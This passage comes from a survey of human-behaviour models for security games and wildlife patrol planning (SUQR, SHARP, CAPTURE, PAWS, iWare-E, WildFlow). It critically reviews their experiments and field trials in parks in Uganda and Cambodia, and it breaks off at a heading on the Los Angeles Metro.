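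Each group of players faced one planning method for five rounds over several weeks. On average, 38 people per group completed all five rounds. Every method began with the maximin plan because there was no data yet to learn from. After each round, the researchers refitted the attacker model to the players' choices and computed new patrols.

SUQR failed at the first refit. On one map, the coverage weight was 2.88 and the reward weight was −0.19, which would mean that poachers were drawn to rangers and put off by animals. Kar and colleagues proved that when the coverage weight is positive, the defender's best plan under the model is a deployment with no randomness. Nine rangers would always stand in the same nine cells, and poachers could safely use the other 16.

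The players had in fact avoided the most heavily guarded cells. Kar and colleagues blamed SUQR's assumption that each extra point of coverage matters equally, and replaced coverage c with

f(c) = δc^γ / [δc^γ + (1 − c)^γ],

where δ and γ are two more numbers to estimate. With the values from one group, δ = 1.2 and γ = 1.6, a coverage of 25 percent counts as 17 percent and a coverage of 75 percent as 87 percent. The players treated low risks as lower than they were and high risks as higher, the opposite of what prospect theory predicts. Abbasi and colleagues found the same reversal in a game about theft in a metro system, where SUQR also outperformed quantal response.

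The new curve made the coverage weight negative, as it should be, but the maximin plan may also have contributed to the earlier wrong sign. Maximin tends to put more coverage on cells with more animals, so coverage and reward rise together and their effects are hard to separate in a fit.

Even with the new curve, SUQR planning did badly in the second round. On one map, the defender averaged −5.26, compared with −0.18 for maximin. On another, SUQR planning needed all five rounds to overtake maximin's total. A version that learned a different set of weights for each attack did worst on both maps. In a park, a round can last weeks or months, and later improvements can't replace the animals killed in the meantime.

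Kar and colleagues attributed the early losses to a lack of variety in the data. Players saw only a few levels of coverage in the first plan, so the fitted model extrapolated from those to predict how they would respond to the rest. SUQR's results improved as players saw more levels in later plans.

Their own model, SHARP (Stochastic Human behavior model with AttRactiveness and Probability weighting), uses the new curve and also accounts for whether past attacks succeeded. Among players whose attack had succeeded, 75 percent next chose a cell with similar coverage, number of animals, penalty and distance, compared with 52 percent of those whose attack had failed. The outcome of the attack may not explain the whole gap, because players who failed had more often chosen heavily guarded cells.

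For each type of cell, SHARP calculates

(successes − failures) / (successes + failures)

in every round and averages the results to get an attractiveness A between −1 and 1. If players haven't yet seen a type of cell, the model estimates its figure from the five most similar types they have seen, giving closer matches more weight. A cell's score is then

(1 − dA)w₁f(c) + (1 + dA)w₂ × animals + (1 + dA)w₃ × penalty + (1 − dA)w₄ × distance.

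When past attacks on a type of cell have succeeded, the model gives more weight to the animals there and less to the guards and the distance. The number d limits this adjustment while data are scarce, rising from 1/4 after the first of five rounds to 1 after the fourth. In an example from Kar and colleagues, where every first-round attack on one type of cell succeeded, the adjustment roughly triples how likely that type is to be chosen relative to the others.

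In the second round on the map where SUQR planning scored −5.26, SHARP scored −0.10. That is only slightly better than maximin, so the main benefit in that round was avoiding a plan as bad as SUQR's. Over all the rounds, SHARP did significantly better than every rival. With d fixed at 1, it still beat SUQR planning but did worse than full SHARP.

An extended study, *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016), repeated the test with wildlife security experts at a national park in Indonesia and again found SHARP superior. It also tested a new reinforcement-learning model, based on a popular one for games in which both sides move at once. That model learns from the results of past actions but did poorly compared with SHARP, so responding to success and failure is not enough by itself to make a good attacker model.

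### Prediction accuracy and the defender's result

Researchers often choose the attacker model that predicts best and assume that it will also produce the best plan. *Beware the Soothsayer* (Ford, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) tested this assumption, first by comparing quantal response and SUQR on the 24-target data from 2013. The more accurate model also gave the defender the better result in 91 percent of comparisons when accuracy was measured by each model's largest prediction error, and in 85 percent when it was measured by average error.

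They then ran games on networks, in which 394 players chose a path to one of three destinations while guards watched some of the connections. They compared four models: quantal response, SUQR, and two extensions of SUQR that accounted for features of the path, such as its length. Lower prediction error was strongly associated with a better result for the defender (a correlation between error and result stronger than −0.7) in only 22 to 24 percent of comparisons.

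The drop from 91 percent is less dramatic than it looks, because a correlation stronger than −0.7 is much easier to get by chance when only two models are compared. The correlation can then only be −1 or 1, so guessing would score 50 percent. Even so, the most accurate model did not reliably lead to the best plan in the network games.

More data of the same kind would probably not have helped, since the models' errors had mostly levelled off by 33 observations. Variety seems to have mattered more. Ford and colleagues trained some models on choices made under maximin, which offered 50 distinct combinations of reward and coverage across 15 networks, and others on choices made under a plan based on SUQR, which offered 86. The second group was about twice as likely to show the strong correlation, although the two sets of data were about the same size. This compares only two training sets, but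 it fits what Kar and colleagues saw in the first round of their game.

A model that predicts attacks more accurately can still lead to a worse defence, because measures of accuracy usually treat errors alike, while some errors hurt the defender more than others. At x = 0.75 in the two-target game, the defender gets −1 wherever the attack comes, so even a badly wrong prediction does no harm. At x = 0.40, every ten percentage points of attacks that shift from B to A lower the defender's result by 0.56.

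One remedy is to train the attacker model for its effect on the defender's plan. In *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, Perrault, Wilder and colleagues (2020) adjusted the model to raise an estimate of the defender's expected payoff instead of the model's predictive accuracy. This gave the defender better results when data were limited. A model trained this way can be wrong about targets where an error wouldn't change the plan much.

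### Varying patrols in order to learn

Kar and Ford and their colleagues found in experiments that a single plan may reveal too little about attackers. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi proved a version of this in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (October 2026). In their model, a defender observes an attacker's choices and tries to recover the rewards behind them. The attacker follows the logit formula, and the rewards are a weighted sum of known features. SUQR is a special case whose features are the presence of a guard, the reward and the penalty.

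They showed that in some games a defender who always uses the same plan can't learn enough to choose a good one, even after infinitely many attacks. The two-target game is an example if the attacker follows SUQR. Suppose the defender keeps x at 0.40 and finds that 62 percent of attacks go to A. The original weights for coverage and reward, −9.85 and 0.37, predict this, but so do weights of −2.45 and 0, which describe an attacker who cares much less about guards and not at all about rewards.

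The two attackers would respond very differently to another plan, x = 0.57. The first would send 5 percent of attacks to A and the second 42 percent. A defender who accepted the second description would choose x = 0.74. If the first were correct, that defender would get −0.96 instead of the −0.44 available at x = 0.57.

Testing x = 0.50 would distinguish the two attackers. Both targets then have the same coverage, so any preference for B must come from its larger reward. The first attacker would choose B 81 percent of the time and the second 50 percent.

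Bergerault and colleagues' method makes such choices automatically. After an initial set of varied plans, it estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, picks the plan whose results should be most informative, observes one response and repeats. The shortfall of the final plan shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of responses after the initial phase, so four times as many responses roughly halve it. The researchers proved that no method can improve on this rate in every game.

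The guarantee covers only the final plan, not the damage from attacks during the learning period, when the defender may be using plans that are informative but weak. In the two-target game, the defender would lose about 0.30 more from each attack at x = 0.50 than from one at x = 0.57. The learning period can also be very long, because the number of responses needed for the guarantee grows exponentially with the attacker's rationality and the size of the rewards.

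In tests with simulated poachers, the method roughly matched or beat all the other methods, including some that learned from an attacker facing an equilibrium plan. But these poachers followed the logit formula with fixed weights, so they didn't change their habits after a success or failure, unlike the players in Kar and colleagues' game, who appeared to.

### Players in place of attackers

Most of the human evidence comes from online workers risking small sums. Players in Nguyen and colleagues' study received one dollar plus a bonus that depended on their choices, and those in Kar and colleagues' study earned an average of $7.60 for five rounds. A terrorist or poacher may face prison or death, and could fear guards even more than the players did. Terrorists may also spend months on a single decision, which might bring their choices closer to maximizing expected value. The experiments don't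 show which effect is larger.

The experts in Israel and Indonesia knew more about security than the online workers, but they were still playing a game in which they had to attack something. A real attacker can choose not to attack, and none of these models estimates how often patrols would deter an attacker altogether.

The players had no reason to mislead the researchers either. An attacker who knows that the defender is learning from past attacks could choose poor targets for a while, accept the losses, and strike better ones once the patrols have moved. Maximum likelihood estimation would count those decoy attacks as evidence of the attacker's real preferences.

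## Predicting poachers from ranger records

Wildlife parks have long records of real attacks, which airports and ports lacked. Rangers in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park log the snares, carcasses and other signs of poaching they find, and researchers have used more than a decade of these logs to model where poachers go.

De Nittis and Trovò (2016) explain in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* that poaching also changes the game itself, because rangers face many attackers who strike repeatedly. Because they attack so frequently, these attackers often spend little time studying the patrols or planning any one attack, so mistakes and incomplete information matter more. Researchers call models for these conditions green security games and also apply them to illegal logging and fishing.

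The best-known system is PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security). Rong Yang and colleagues introduced it in 2014, and several universities later developed it. PAWS predicts the risk of poaching in each part of a park and uses these predictions to plan patrol routes. The first version used SUQR to predict poachers' choices, but researchers have since replaced the prediction model several times.

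### What the records leave out

Researchers divide a park into cells of one square kilometre, and the records into periods that usually last a few months. Each cell has fixed features, such as its slope, animal density and distance from the nearest road, river and village. For each cell and period, the records also show the patrol effort, which is the distance rangers covered, and whether they found signs of poaching.

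A snare proves that a poacher was there, but rangers can miss snares because poachers hide them in dense grass and patrols follow only a few paths through each cell. A patrol that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the cell has no snares. Rangers also patrol some cells more than others and have never entered some, so the records depend on where rangers search as well as where poachers set snares.

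Positive records are rare. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) reports about six negative records for each positive one in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, and about 20 in Queen Elizabeth. The abstract puts the most extreme imbalance at 200 to one, but the paper's counts for Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia give about 280 to one, and 400 to one in the dry season. A model that predicted no poaching anywhere in Srepok would be right more than 99 percent of the time but useless to the rangers.

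Researchers therefore often measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen positive record than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

### CAPTURE and the hidden attacks

SUQR was a poor fit for these records. Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues (2016) pointed out that PAWS had assumed that rangers see every sign of poaching, that poachers' choices don't depend on their past actions, and that the number of poachers is known. Their model, CAPTURE, drops all three assumptions.

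CAPTURE has two layers. The first gives the probability that poachers attack a cell,

1 / [1 + exp(−s)],

where s is a weighted sum of the cell's features, its current coverage and whether poachers attacked it in the previous period. Because each cell has its own probability, the planner doesn't need to know how many poachers there are. The second layer gives the probability that rangers find signs of an attack that did happen. This is the coverage multiplied by a detection rate that depends on features such as slope and habitat.

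Nobody observes the attacks themselves, so Nguyen and colleagues fitted the model by expectation maximization. The algorithm estimates how likely each cell is to have been attacked given the current weights, adjusts the weights to fit those estimates, and repeats.

It is hard to separate how often poachers attack from how often rangers detect the attacks. Suppose rangers find snares in 10 percent of cells of a certain kind when they visit each cell once. Poachers might attack 20 percent of these cells and rangers find half the snares, or poachers might attack 40 percent and rangers find a quarter. A second, independent visit would help, since after both visits rangers would have found snares in 15 percent of the cells in the first case and 17.5 percent in the second. CAPTURE combines all the visits in a period into one record, so it has to rely more on the assumed formulas to distinguish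 the two cases.

Nguyen and colleagues tested CAPTURE on 12 years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park. Its average AUC was 0.75 for the poaching of commercially valuable animals and 0.74 for other animals, compared with 0.58 and 0.57 for SUQR. Removing the memory of past attacks lowered CAPTURE's scores by only 0.03 to 0.04, so most of the improvement probably came from accounting for signs of poaching that rangers missed.

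The weight on coverage measures how strongly poachers appear to avoid patrols. For one season and type of poaching, it was negative in every year from 2009 to 2014. Nguyen and colleagues took this as the first real-world evidence that patrols affect poachers. But the weight ranged from −0.7 to −17.39 over those years. Raising coverage from zero to 10 percent would cut the odds of an attack by 7 percent under the first weight and by 82 percent under the second.

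The weight jumped from −1.78 in 2013 to −17.39 in 2014. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a change in poachers' behaviour, but they trained each model on four years of records, so the two estimates probably share three years of data. A tenfold change from replacing one year suggests that the records don't determine the weight precisely. Coverage also appears in both layers of the model. More coverage makes attacks rarer but easier to find, and these two effects partly cancel in the data.

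### Decision trees and the hybrid model

*Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (Kar, Ford and colleagues, 2017) reports that CAPTURE's first layer, when used for forecasting, sometimes predicted near-certain attacks in 80 percent of cells. The fitting procedure measures how well a model predicts what rangers find. If the detection layer filters out the excess attacks, the model can fit well overall even though its attack predictions are useless.

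CAPTURE also used patrol coverage from the period it was predicting, which poachers may not know in advance. When Kar and colleagues used the previous period's coverage instead, the model did about as well as a baseline that predicted an attack everywhere. Fitting the model took about six hours, and the rangers in Uganda had limited computing power.

Their replacement, INTERCEPT, uses decision trees. A decision tree sorts cells into groups by a series of simple tests, such as whether a cell is near a road and has many animals, and makes the same prediction for every cell in a group. INTERCEPT takes a majority vote of five trees. Two of them also test whether a cell is next to several others where the model already predicts attacks, which helps them detect hot spots. Two more are trained with a lower penalty for false alarms, because some apparent false alarms are attacks that rangers missed.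 A conservation expert could read and check the rules.

Kar and colleagues compared models by a score that Wee Sun Lee and Bing Liu had proposed for data with unreliable negatives. It is

(share of known attacks that the model flags)² / (share of all cells that the model flags).

Flagging every cell scores 1, and flagging a random half scores 0.5. A model must be selective to score above 1. INTERCEPT scored 5.83 on the 2014 records and 3.46 on the 2015 records, while CAPTURE scored 3.52 and 1.08.

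These tests were easier than real forecasting. Kar and colleagues removed about 10 percent of the test records because they contradicted training records with the same features and a similar level of patrolling. Some of the contradictions would have come from snares that rangers missed, but others may have come from cells where poaching had started or stopped, which are the most important changes to forecast. INTERCEPT also treats a cell as attackable if rangers had found signs of poaching there at any time in the training period, so it mostly predicts where poachers go, not when.

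In 2017, Gholami, Ford and colleagues reintroduced time as a factor in *Taking it for a Test Drive*. They used bagging, which trains many trees, each on a random resample of the records, and averages their results. They then adjusted the predictions in some areas with a Markov random field, a model in which the chance of an attack on a cell depends partly on attacks in neighbouring cells and periods, and on the previous period's patrol coverage.

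The Markov random field worked only where there was plenty of data. The hybrid scored no more than 1.44 in any of the three test years when it used one set of weights for the whole park. Gholami and colleagues therefore divided the park into 22 areas with separate weights, and applied the random field only to regularly patrolled cells in the areas where rangers had found the most poaching per kilometre.

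The table gives the Lee–Liu scores for Queen Elizabeth from both papers.

| Model | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every cell | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CAPTURE | 3.52 | 1.08 | – |
| Flag every cell with a past attack | 4.09 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| INTERCEPT | 5.83 | 3.46 | 2.23 |
| Bagged trees | 6.18 | 3.83 | 4.75 |
| Hybrid | 6.44 | 4.32 | 4.88 |

Bagging accounts for most of the hybrid's advantage over INTERCEPT in 2014 and 2016. The simplest useful rule, which predicts poachers wherever rangers have found them before, beat CAPTURE in both years and INTERCEPT in 2016. Comparisons with CAPTURE and INTERCEPT are rough because the two papers did not use identical test data. Signs of poaching appeared in 3 percent of the 2014 test cells in the first paper and 6 percent in the second.

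### Patrol effort and uncertainty

When rangers found nothing in a cell, the hybrid still treated the record much the same whether they had walked 200 metres or six kilometres. In 2018, Gholami, Mc Carthy and colleagues introduced iWare-E, which accounts for patrol effort. It trains a series of classifiers, each with a different minimum patrol effort for negative records. The first uses every record. Later ones drop the negative records from lightly patrolled cells, which are the least reliable, but keep all the positive ones. The model then combines the classifiers' predictions.

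Xu and colleagues improved how iWare-E sets its thresholds and weights its classifiers. They also built a version from Gaussian processes instead of decision trees. A Gaussian process predicts the risk in a cell from the records of similar cells, and gives a variance that is larger when there are few similar records. The next table gives the average AUC over three test years.

| Park | Trees | Trees with iWare-E | Gaussian processes | Gaussian processes with iWare-E |
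|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Queen Elizabeth | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Srepok | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Srepok, dry season | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.76 |

Filtering by patrol effort helped in every park. With the filter, Gaussian processes were no more accurate than trees in Uganda but clearly better in Srepok, where positive records are scarcest. The scores for Queen Elizabeth are no higher than CAPTURE's 0.75, but the studies used different test years and divided the records differently, and CAPTURE had the advantage of being given the current coverage.

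The main reason for using Gaussian processes was their measure of uncertainty. Trees can provide one too, from how much their predictions differ, but in a test on Murchison Falls this measure had a correlation of 0.98 with the predicted risk, so it added almost no information. For Gaussian processes the correlation was −0.20, and their uncertainty was highest in the park's southeast, where rangers had seldom patrolled.

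This kind of uncertainty reflects gaps in the records, so a planner can't use it to detect a change in poachers' habits in a cell where rangers have plenty of old data.

### The poacher's reaction to patrols

CAPTURE and its successors gained accuracy, but they predict each cell separately, so lowering the attack probability in one cell doesn't raise it in another. In SUQR, the attack probabilities add up to one, so a poacher who avoids one cell must go to another. Suppose two cells are equally likely targets, with a probability of 50 percent each, and extra patrols lower the first cell's score by one. SUQR predicts 27 percent for the first cell and 73 percent for the second. With separate logistic formulas, the first also falls to 27 percent, but the second stays at 50, so the predicted total amount of poaching falls.

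In the model of Xu and colleagues, the only input that changes over time is the cell's patrol effort in the previous period. They included it to represent deterrence, but the method does not require predicted poaching to fall as patrol effort rises. If rangers usually go where they expect to find poachers, high effort in one period may predict more poaching in the next. This correlation can improve a forecast as long as rangers keep to their habits, but a planner who took it as the effect of patrols would conclude that rangers attract poachers. SUQR's positive weight on coverage in the online game similarly implied that coverage attracted attackers.

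The model is least reliable when patrols change sharply, for example when a park doubles its staff or sends most of its rangers to a new area. A decision tree makes the same prediction for any patrol effort above its highest threshold. A Gaussian process at least gives higher uncertainty at levels of effort that are rare in the records. Neither includes the effort in neighbouring cells, so neither can predict where poachers will go when patrols drive them out of a cell. Later studies have tried to measure deterrence and displacement directly.

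Other researchers modeled how poachers react to patrols, but without real-world data. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Security Games with Real-Time Information*, planned patrols that follow footprints as rangers find them, against a poacher who always responds in the best possible way. Xu and colleagues objected to the lack of data and added that such models take too long to solve for parks with thousands of cells.

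### Planning with uncertain predictions

To plan patrols, Xu and colleagues estimate for each cell how the chance of finding poaching grows with patrol effort. They approximate each of these curves with straight segments, as PASAQ does, and a mixed-integer program finds the routes that start and end at a patrol post and have the highest total. To account for uncertainty, they replace the predicted chance g in each cell with

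g × (1 − βν),

where ν is the model's uncertainty about the cell, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and β sets how cautious the planner is. At β = 0 the planner ignores uncertainty.

The abstract reports that the cautious plan raises the detection of snares by an average of 30 percent. Xu and colleagues calculated this figure without having rangers test the two plans in the field. They scored both plans with the same penalized formula, and the same value of β, that the cautious plan was designed to maximize, so it was very unlikely to score lower.

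An example shows why the figure can't be read as extra snares found. Suppose a ranger can visit one of two cells. The first has a predicted 0.5 chance of yielding a snare, with an uncertainty of 0.8. The second has a predicted chance of 0.4, with an uncertainty of 0.2. With β = 1, the penalized scores are 0.10 and 0.32, so the cautious plan sends the ranger to the second cell. This more than triples the score but lowers the predicted chance of finding a snare from 0.5 to 0.4. The cautious plan might still do better in practice if the model tends to overrate uncertain cells, but the calculation doesn't test that. The field tests in the same paper checked the risk predictions, not these plans.

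Unlike maximin, which protects against an attack on any target, this planner sends fewer rangers to places where its predictions are uncertain, because its objective includes the attacks that rangers detect but not the harm from those they miss. If rangers followed such plans for years, the gaps in the records would remain. Xu and colleagues suggest that a park could also use the uncertainty map to choose where to collect more data.

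#### Minimax regret

Another approach, minimax regret, considers a range of possible poachers and chooses the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. A plan's regret is the difference between its result and the best result the defender could have had by knowing the poacher's behaviour in advance.

In the two-target game, suppose the attacker is either perfectly rational or completely random. The defender's best plan against the rational attacker yields 0.40, and the best plan against the random one yields 0. Maximin, with x = 0.75, yields −1 against both, so its regrets are 1.40 and 1. The minimax-regret plan, with x = 0.70, yields −0.80 against the rational attacker and −1.20 against the random one, so its regret is 1.20 in both cases. It does slightly worse than maximin against the random attacker, but it reduces the larger regret, which is against the rational one.

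Lily Xu, Andrew Perrault and colleagues applied this idea to ranger patrols in 2021. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025), by Kong, Wang, Pan and colleagues, describes their model of poachers as linear, with each uncertain quantity allowed to lie anywhere within an interval. Xu and her colleagues found their patrol plan with a double oracle algorithm, which starts by solving a small game with a few patrol plans and a few possible poachers. It then repeatedly adds the best new plan against the current mix of poachers, and the new poacher against whom the current mix of plans does worst, until neither addition makes much difference.

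This method doesn't need probabilities for the different poachers, but someone has to choose the intervals. The planner prepares for poachers who don't exist if the intervals are too wide, and may leave out the real poacher if they are too narrow.

#### Training for the patrol plan

A planner can also address prediction errors while training the model, by judging its predictions by the patrols they lead to. Perrault, Wilder and colleagues used this approach, called decision-focused training. At each training step, the optimizer computes the best patrols for the current predictions, and the algorithm calculates how those patrols would change if each prediction changed slightly.

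In a park, however, the records show only what poachers did under the old patrols. Estimating how they would have responded to new patrols again requires an assumption about how they react, the part of their behaviour that the records show least about.

### Generative models of poachers

The earlier models predict a separate risk for each cell or assume a simple formula for the poacher's behavior. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* instead uses a diffusion model, the kind of system behind many image generators. During training, the algorithm adds random noise to real maps of poaching and the model learns to remove it. The trained model can then turn noise into new, plausible maps of poaching, given the previous month's patrols. A set of these maps can show which cells tend to be attacked together.

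Because the model may be wrong, the planner prepares for the worst distribution of maps within a fixed distance of the one the model learned. In this worst case, each map z has a probability proportional to

(learned probability of z) × exp(−γ × defender's result if z occurs),

where a larger γ allows a greater departure from the model. For example, if the defender gets 2 under one map and 1 under another, and the model considers them equally likely, γ = 0.5 changes their probabilities to 38 and 62 percent. The defender's expected result falls from 1.50 to 1.38. At γ = 0 the planner trusts the model completely. Like COBRA, this method limits how far the attacker can depart from a prediction, but the limit applies to whole patterns of poaching across the park.

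On records from Murchison Falls and on synthetic data, the robust plans had 62 to 74 percent less average regret than plans based on the assumption that the diffusion model was correct. The comparison did not include the minimax-regret planner or one that used Gaussian processes. It also treated the recorded poaching as the truth, although rangers miss many snares, and the records can't show how poachers would have reacted to the new patrols. The diffusion model was only slightly more accurate than the other models, with a mean squared error of 23.5, compared with 24.2 for a Gaussian process and 24.4 for linear regression.

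That small lead disappeared in *Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers. It added landscape features to the data and, like CAPTURE, modeled attacks separately from detection. It compared models by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a model flags most of the cells where rangers find poaching and raises few false alarms.

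| Model | Murchison Falls | Queen Elizabeth |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.367 | 0.186 |
| Gaussian process | 0.342 | 0.161 |
| Graph neural network | 0.384 | 0.162 |
| Diffusion model | 0.347 | 0.155 |
| WildFlow | 0.411 | 0.205 |

Plain logistic regression beat the Gaussian process and the diffusion model in both parks. Kong and colleagues attribute this to small, noisy datasets, in which complicated models easily fit chance patterns instead of real ones. Parks have up to 20 years of records, but staffing, prices and land use change so much that the researchers trained their models on only the latest three years.

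Their own model, WildFlow, starts from the logistic regression's predictions. It uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion that can start from any rough guess instead of pure noise, and learns to turn that guess into a better map. A neural network passes information between neighbouring cells, so predicted attacks in one cell can depend on patrols in the cells around it. WildFlow also uses the result of each visit separately, which provides more information about how often rangers miss snares.

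On average, WildFlow scored 7 percent higher than the best competing model in Murchison Falls and 10 percent higher in Queen Elizabeth, though the graph neural network scored higher in some years. WildFlow's largest gains over logistic regression tended to be in cells near heavy patrolling, where displaced poachers might be expected to turn up. All the tests used clusters of cells around the places where rangers had recorded the most poaching that month, so they don't show how well the model would predict poaching across a whole park. Kong and colleagues planned to test this in field pilots in Murchison Falls and in Nigeria's Cross River National Park.

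## What the field trials measured

A model's score on old records shows only how well it would have predicted past finds. Field trials can test whether rangers find poaching where the model predicts it, whether patrols planned with the model catch more than other patrols, and whether harm falls. Most of the park trials tested only the predictions. The best evidence on catches comes from ticket inspections on the Los Angeles Metro. None of the trials measured harm, though researchers have looked for signs of deterrence in ranger records.

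| Trial | Comparison | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, 2014–15 | An earlier tiger survey | Whether routes were usable, signs found |
| Queen Elizabeth, one month | Past monthly averages | Predictions |
| Queen Elizabeth, 27 areas | Areas with lower predicted risk | Predictions |
| Murchison Falls, 2017–18 | Areas with lower predicted risk | Predictions |
| Srepok, 2018–19 | Areas with lower predicted risk | Predictions |
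| Los Angeles Metro, 21 days in 2013 | Random schedules | Catches |
| Los Angeles Metro, eight-hour exercise | Schedules made by people | Observers' impressions |

### The first patrol routes

The first test of PAWS, in Queen Elizabeth National Park in spring 2014, lasted three days and mainly revealed flaws in the routes. One route crossed a body of water, so the patrollers walked along the shore instead. In November, a four-day patrol in Malaysia had to leave its planned route because the software had drawn a straight line over very steep ground.

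*PAWS* (Fang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner rebuilt around a virtual street map. The map links easily reached points along ridgelines and streams, which animals, poachers and patrollers all tend to follow. On gentle slopes, it counts each kilometre of ascent as eight extra kilometres on the flat. The planner still uses SUQR to predict poachers' choices, and it uses minimax regret to allow for uncertainty about where the animals are.

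Teams of three to seven people then began regular patrols in Malaysia, each lasting four or five days. In 130 kilometres of patrols, they found 0.86 signs of human activity per kilometre, compared with 0.57 in 625 kilometres of earlier patrols. Signs of animals rose from 0.18 to 0.41 per kilometre. On the 20 kilometres through areas the patrollers had never visited, they found 1.09 human signs per kilometre, or about 22 in all.

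Fang and colleagues warn that this is not a fair comparison, because the earlier patrols were surveying tigers. The street map could also explain much of the increase, since it routes patrols along ridgelines, where people and animals leave more signs, and would do so under any attacker model. The patrol planners said the software's most probable routes were close to the ones they would have chosen. That suggests PAWS could save them work, but it gives less reason to expect a large gain in catches.

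### One month in Queen Elizabeth

The next trial tested INTERCEPT, the model based on decision trees. For one month, rangers patrolled two areas of about nine square kilometres each, where patrols had been rare and the model predicted several attacks. Kar and colleagues reported that the rangers found a poached elephant and more than a dozen snares, including a roll of elephant snares that poachers had not yet set.

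*Evaluation of Predictive Models for Wildlife Poaching Activity through Controlled Field Test* (Gholami, Ford and colleagues) compared that month with the average for 2003 to 2015 in and around the same areas. Rangers recorded 25 signs of illegal activity, against an average of 2.28. But 19 of these were signs of trespassing, such as litter and ashes. Excluding trespassing, the count was 6, against an average of 2.08.

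Even the smaller gap is hard to interpret. Rangers had seldom patrolled these areas, so the low average partly reflects how little they had searched. They also did not search any low-risk areas equally hard during the same month. Xu and colleagues call the results inconclusive because there was no control group.

### High-risk and low-risk areas

A larger test in the same park compared areas where the hybrid model predicted different amounts of snaring. Gholami and colleagues divided the land near patrol posts into 544 overlapping candidate areas, each three kilometres by three. An area counted as high-risk if the model predicted attacks in at least five of its nine cells. Fifty areas, or 9 percent, qualified. Rangers patrolled five high-risk areas and 22 low-risk ones without knowing which were which.

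| | High-risk areas | Low-risk areas |
|---|---|---|
| Areas patrolled | 5 | 22 |
| Distance walked | 130 km | 322 km |
| Snare findings | 15 | 4 |
| Findings per kilometre | 0.116 | 0.012 |
| Areas with any finding | 2 | 3 |

Rangers made more than three times as many findings in the high-risk areas, despite walking less than half as far there. Gholami and colleagues report twelve times as many findings per kilometre, which matches the rounded rates of 0.12 and 0.01, but the unrounded figures give about nine times as many. The original paper gives the length of the test as five months, while the later summary gives eight months but the same counts.

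The result depends heavily on one area. The published mean and standard deviation for the high-risk areas imply that one had 12 findings, another had 3, and the other three had none. Snares were found in 2 of the 5 high-risk areas, compared with 3 of the 22 low-risk ones, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 22 percent of the time. The trial is encouraging, but five high-risk areas were too few to show how reliably the model ranks areas.

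### Three levels of risk

Xu and colleagues ran larger tests in Murchison Falls in Uganda and Srepok in Cambodia, in areas that the model rated as high, medium or low risk. They chose places that rangers had seldom patrolled, so that the model couldn't succeed just by identifying well-known hot spots. In Srepok, they excluded the half of the park that rangers had patrolled most and selected five blocks of nine square kilometres at each risk level. Rangers again did not know the ratings.

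The table gives the number of one-kilometre cells where rangers found poaching, out of those they patrolled.

| Trial | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 (33%) | 5 of 21 (24%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 (47%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 1 of 13 (8%) |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 (33%) | 5 of 40 (13%) | 0 of 36 |
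| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 (32%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | None |

In all four trials, patrols found less poaching where the predicted risk was lower, and the differences were statistically significant in both parks. In Murchison Falls, patrols found poaching in a total of 38 cells over five months.

The evidence from Srepok is stronger, because rangers there put similar effort into each risk level. In the first trial they covered 104 kilometres in high-risk cells, 111 in medium-risk cells and 84 in low-risk cells. Rangers in Murchison Falls covered 269, 115 and 58 kilometres, so some of the extra finds in high-risk cells may have come from longer searches. The number of cells where they found poaching, per kilometre covered, was 0.086 for high risk, 0.104 for medium risk and 0.052 for low risk. This rate is biased against the levels that rangers searched most, because a cell counts only once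 however long they search it. The Murchison Falls data therefore separate low risk from the other two levels better than they separate medium from high.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the rangers in Murchison Falls walked further in high-risk areas because they already had a sense of where poachers go. If so, the model's predictions matched the rangers' judgment. The trial doesn't show whether the model can identify better places to patrol than the rangers would, because it had no comparison group of areas that rangers picked themselves.

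#### The thousand snares

During the first month in Srepok, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with 200 or 300 in a typical month. This is the most striking number from any of the park trials, but the trial was not designed to measure it. A third of the test blocks were places where the model predicted little poaching, so the patrols were not meant to catch as much as possible.

Many of the snares may also have come from elsewhere in the park. Rangers found poaching in 32 cells that month, but the test blocks had only 19 such cells over two months, so at least 13 must have been outside the blocks. The month was in the dry season, when rangers can cross rivers that are impassable in the wet season, and the park had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016. Any of these factors could have raised the total even if the predictions had no effect.

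#### PAWS and SMART

The researchers hoped to spread PAWS through SMART, the Spatial Monitoring and Reporting Tool, which rangers use to record patrols. Xu and colleagues reported that more than 800 protected areas in 55 countries used SMART, and expected PAWS to become part of it within a year. In November 2020, Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* described PAWS as making its predictions from patrol records kept in SMART. That description doesn't show how many parks used the predictions, and the 800 protected areas are only the places PAWS might reach.

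### Do planned patrols catch more?

To find out whether a model improves catches, researchers have to compare patrols planned with it to patrols planned another way. Gholami and colleagues describe one earlier park trial that tried to do this. Rob Critchlow and other conservation scientists used their own statistical model to choose three areas of Queen Elizabeth for rangers to patrol, aiming to raise finds per kilometre. Detection of illegal activity rose significantly in two of the three.

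#### Interrupted patrols on the Los Angeles Metro

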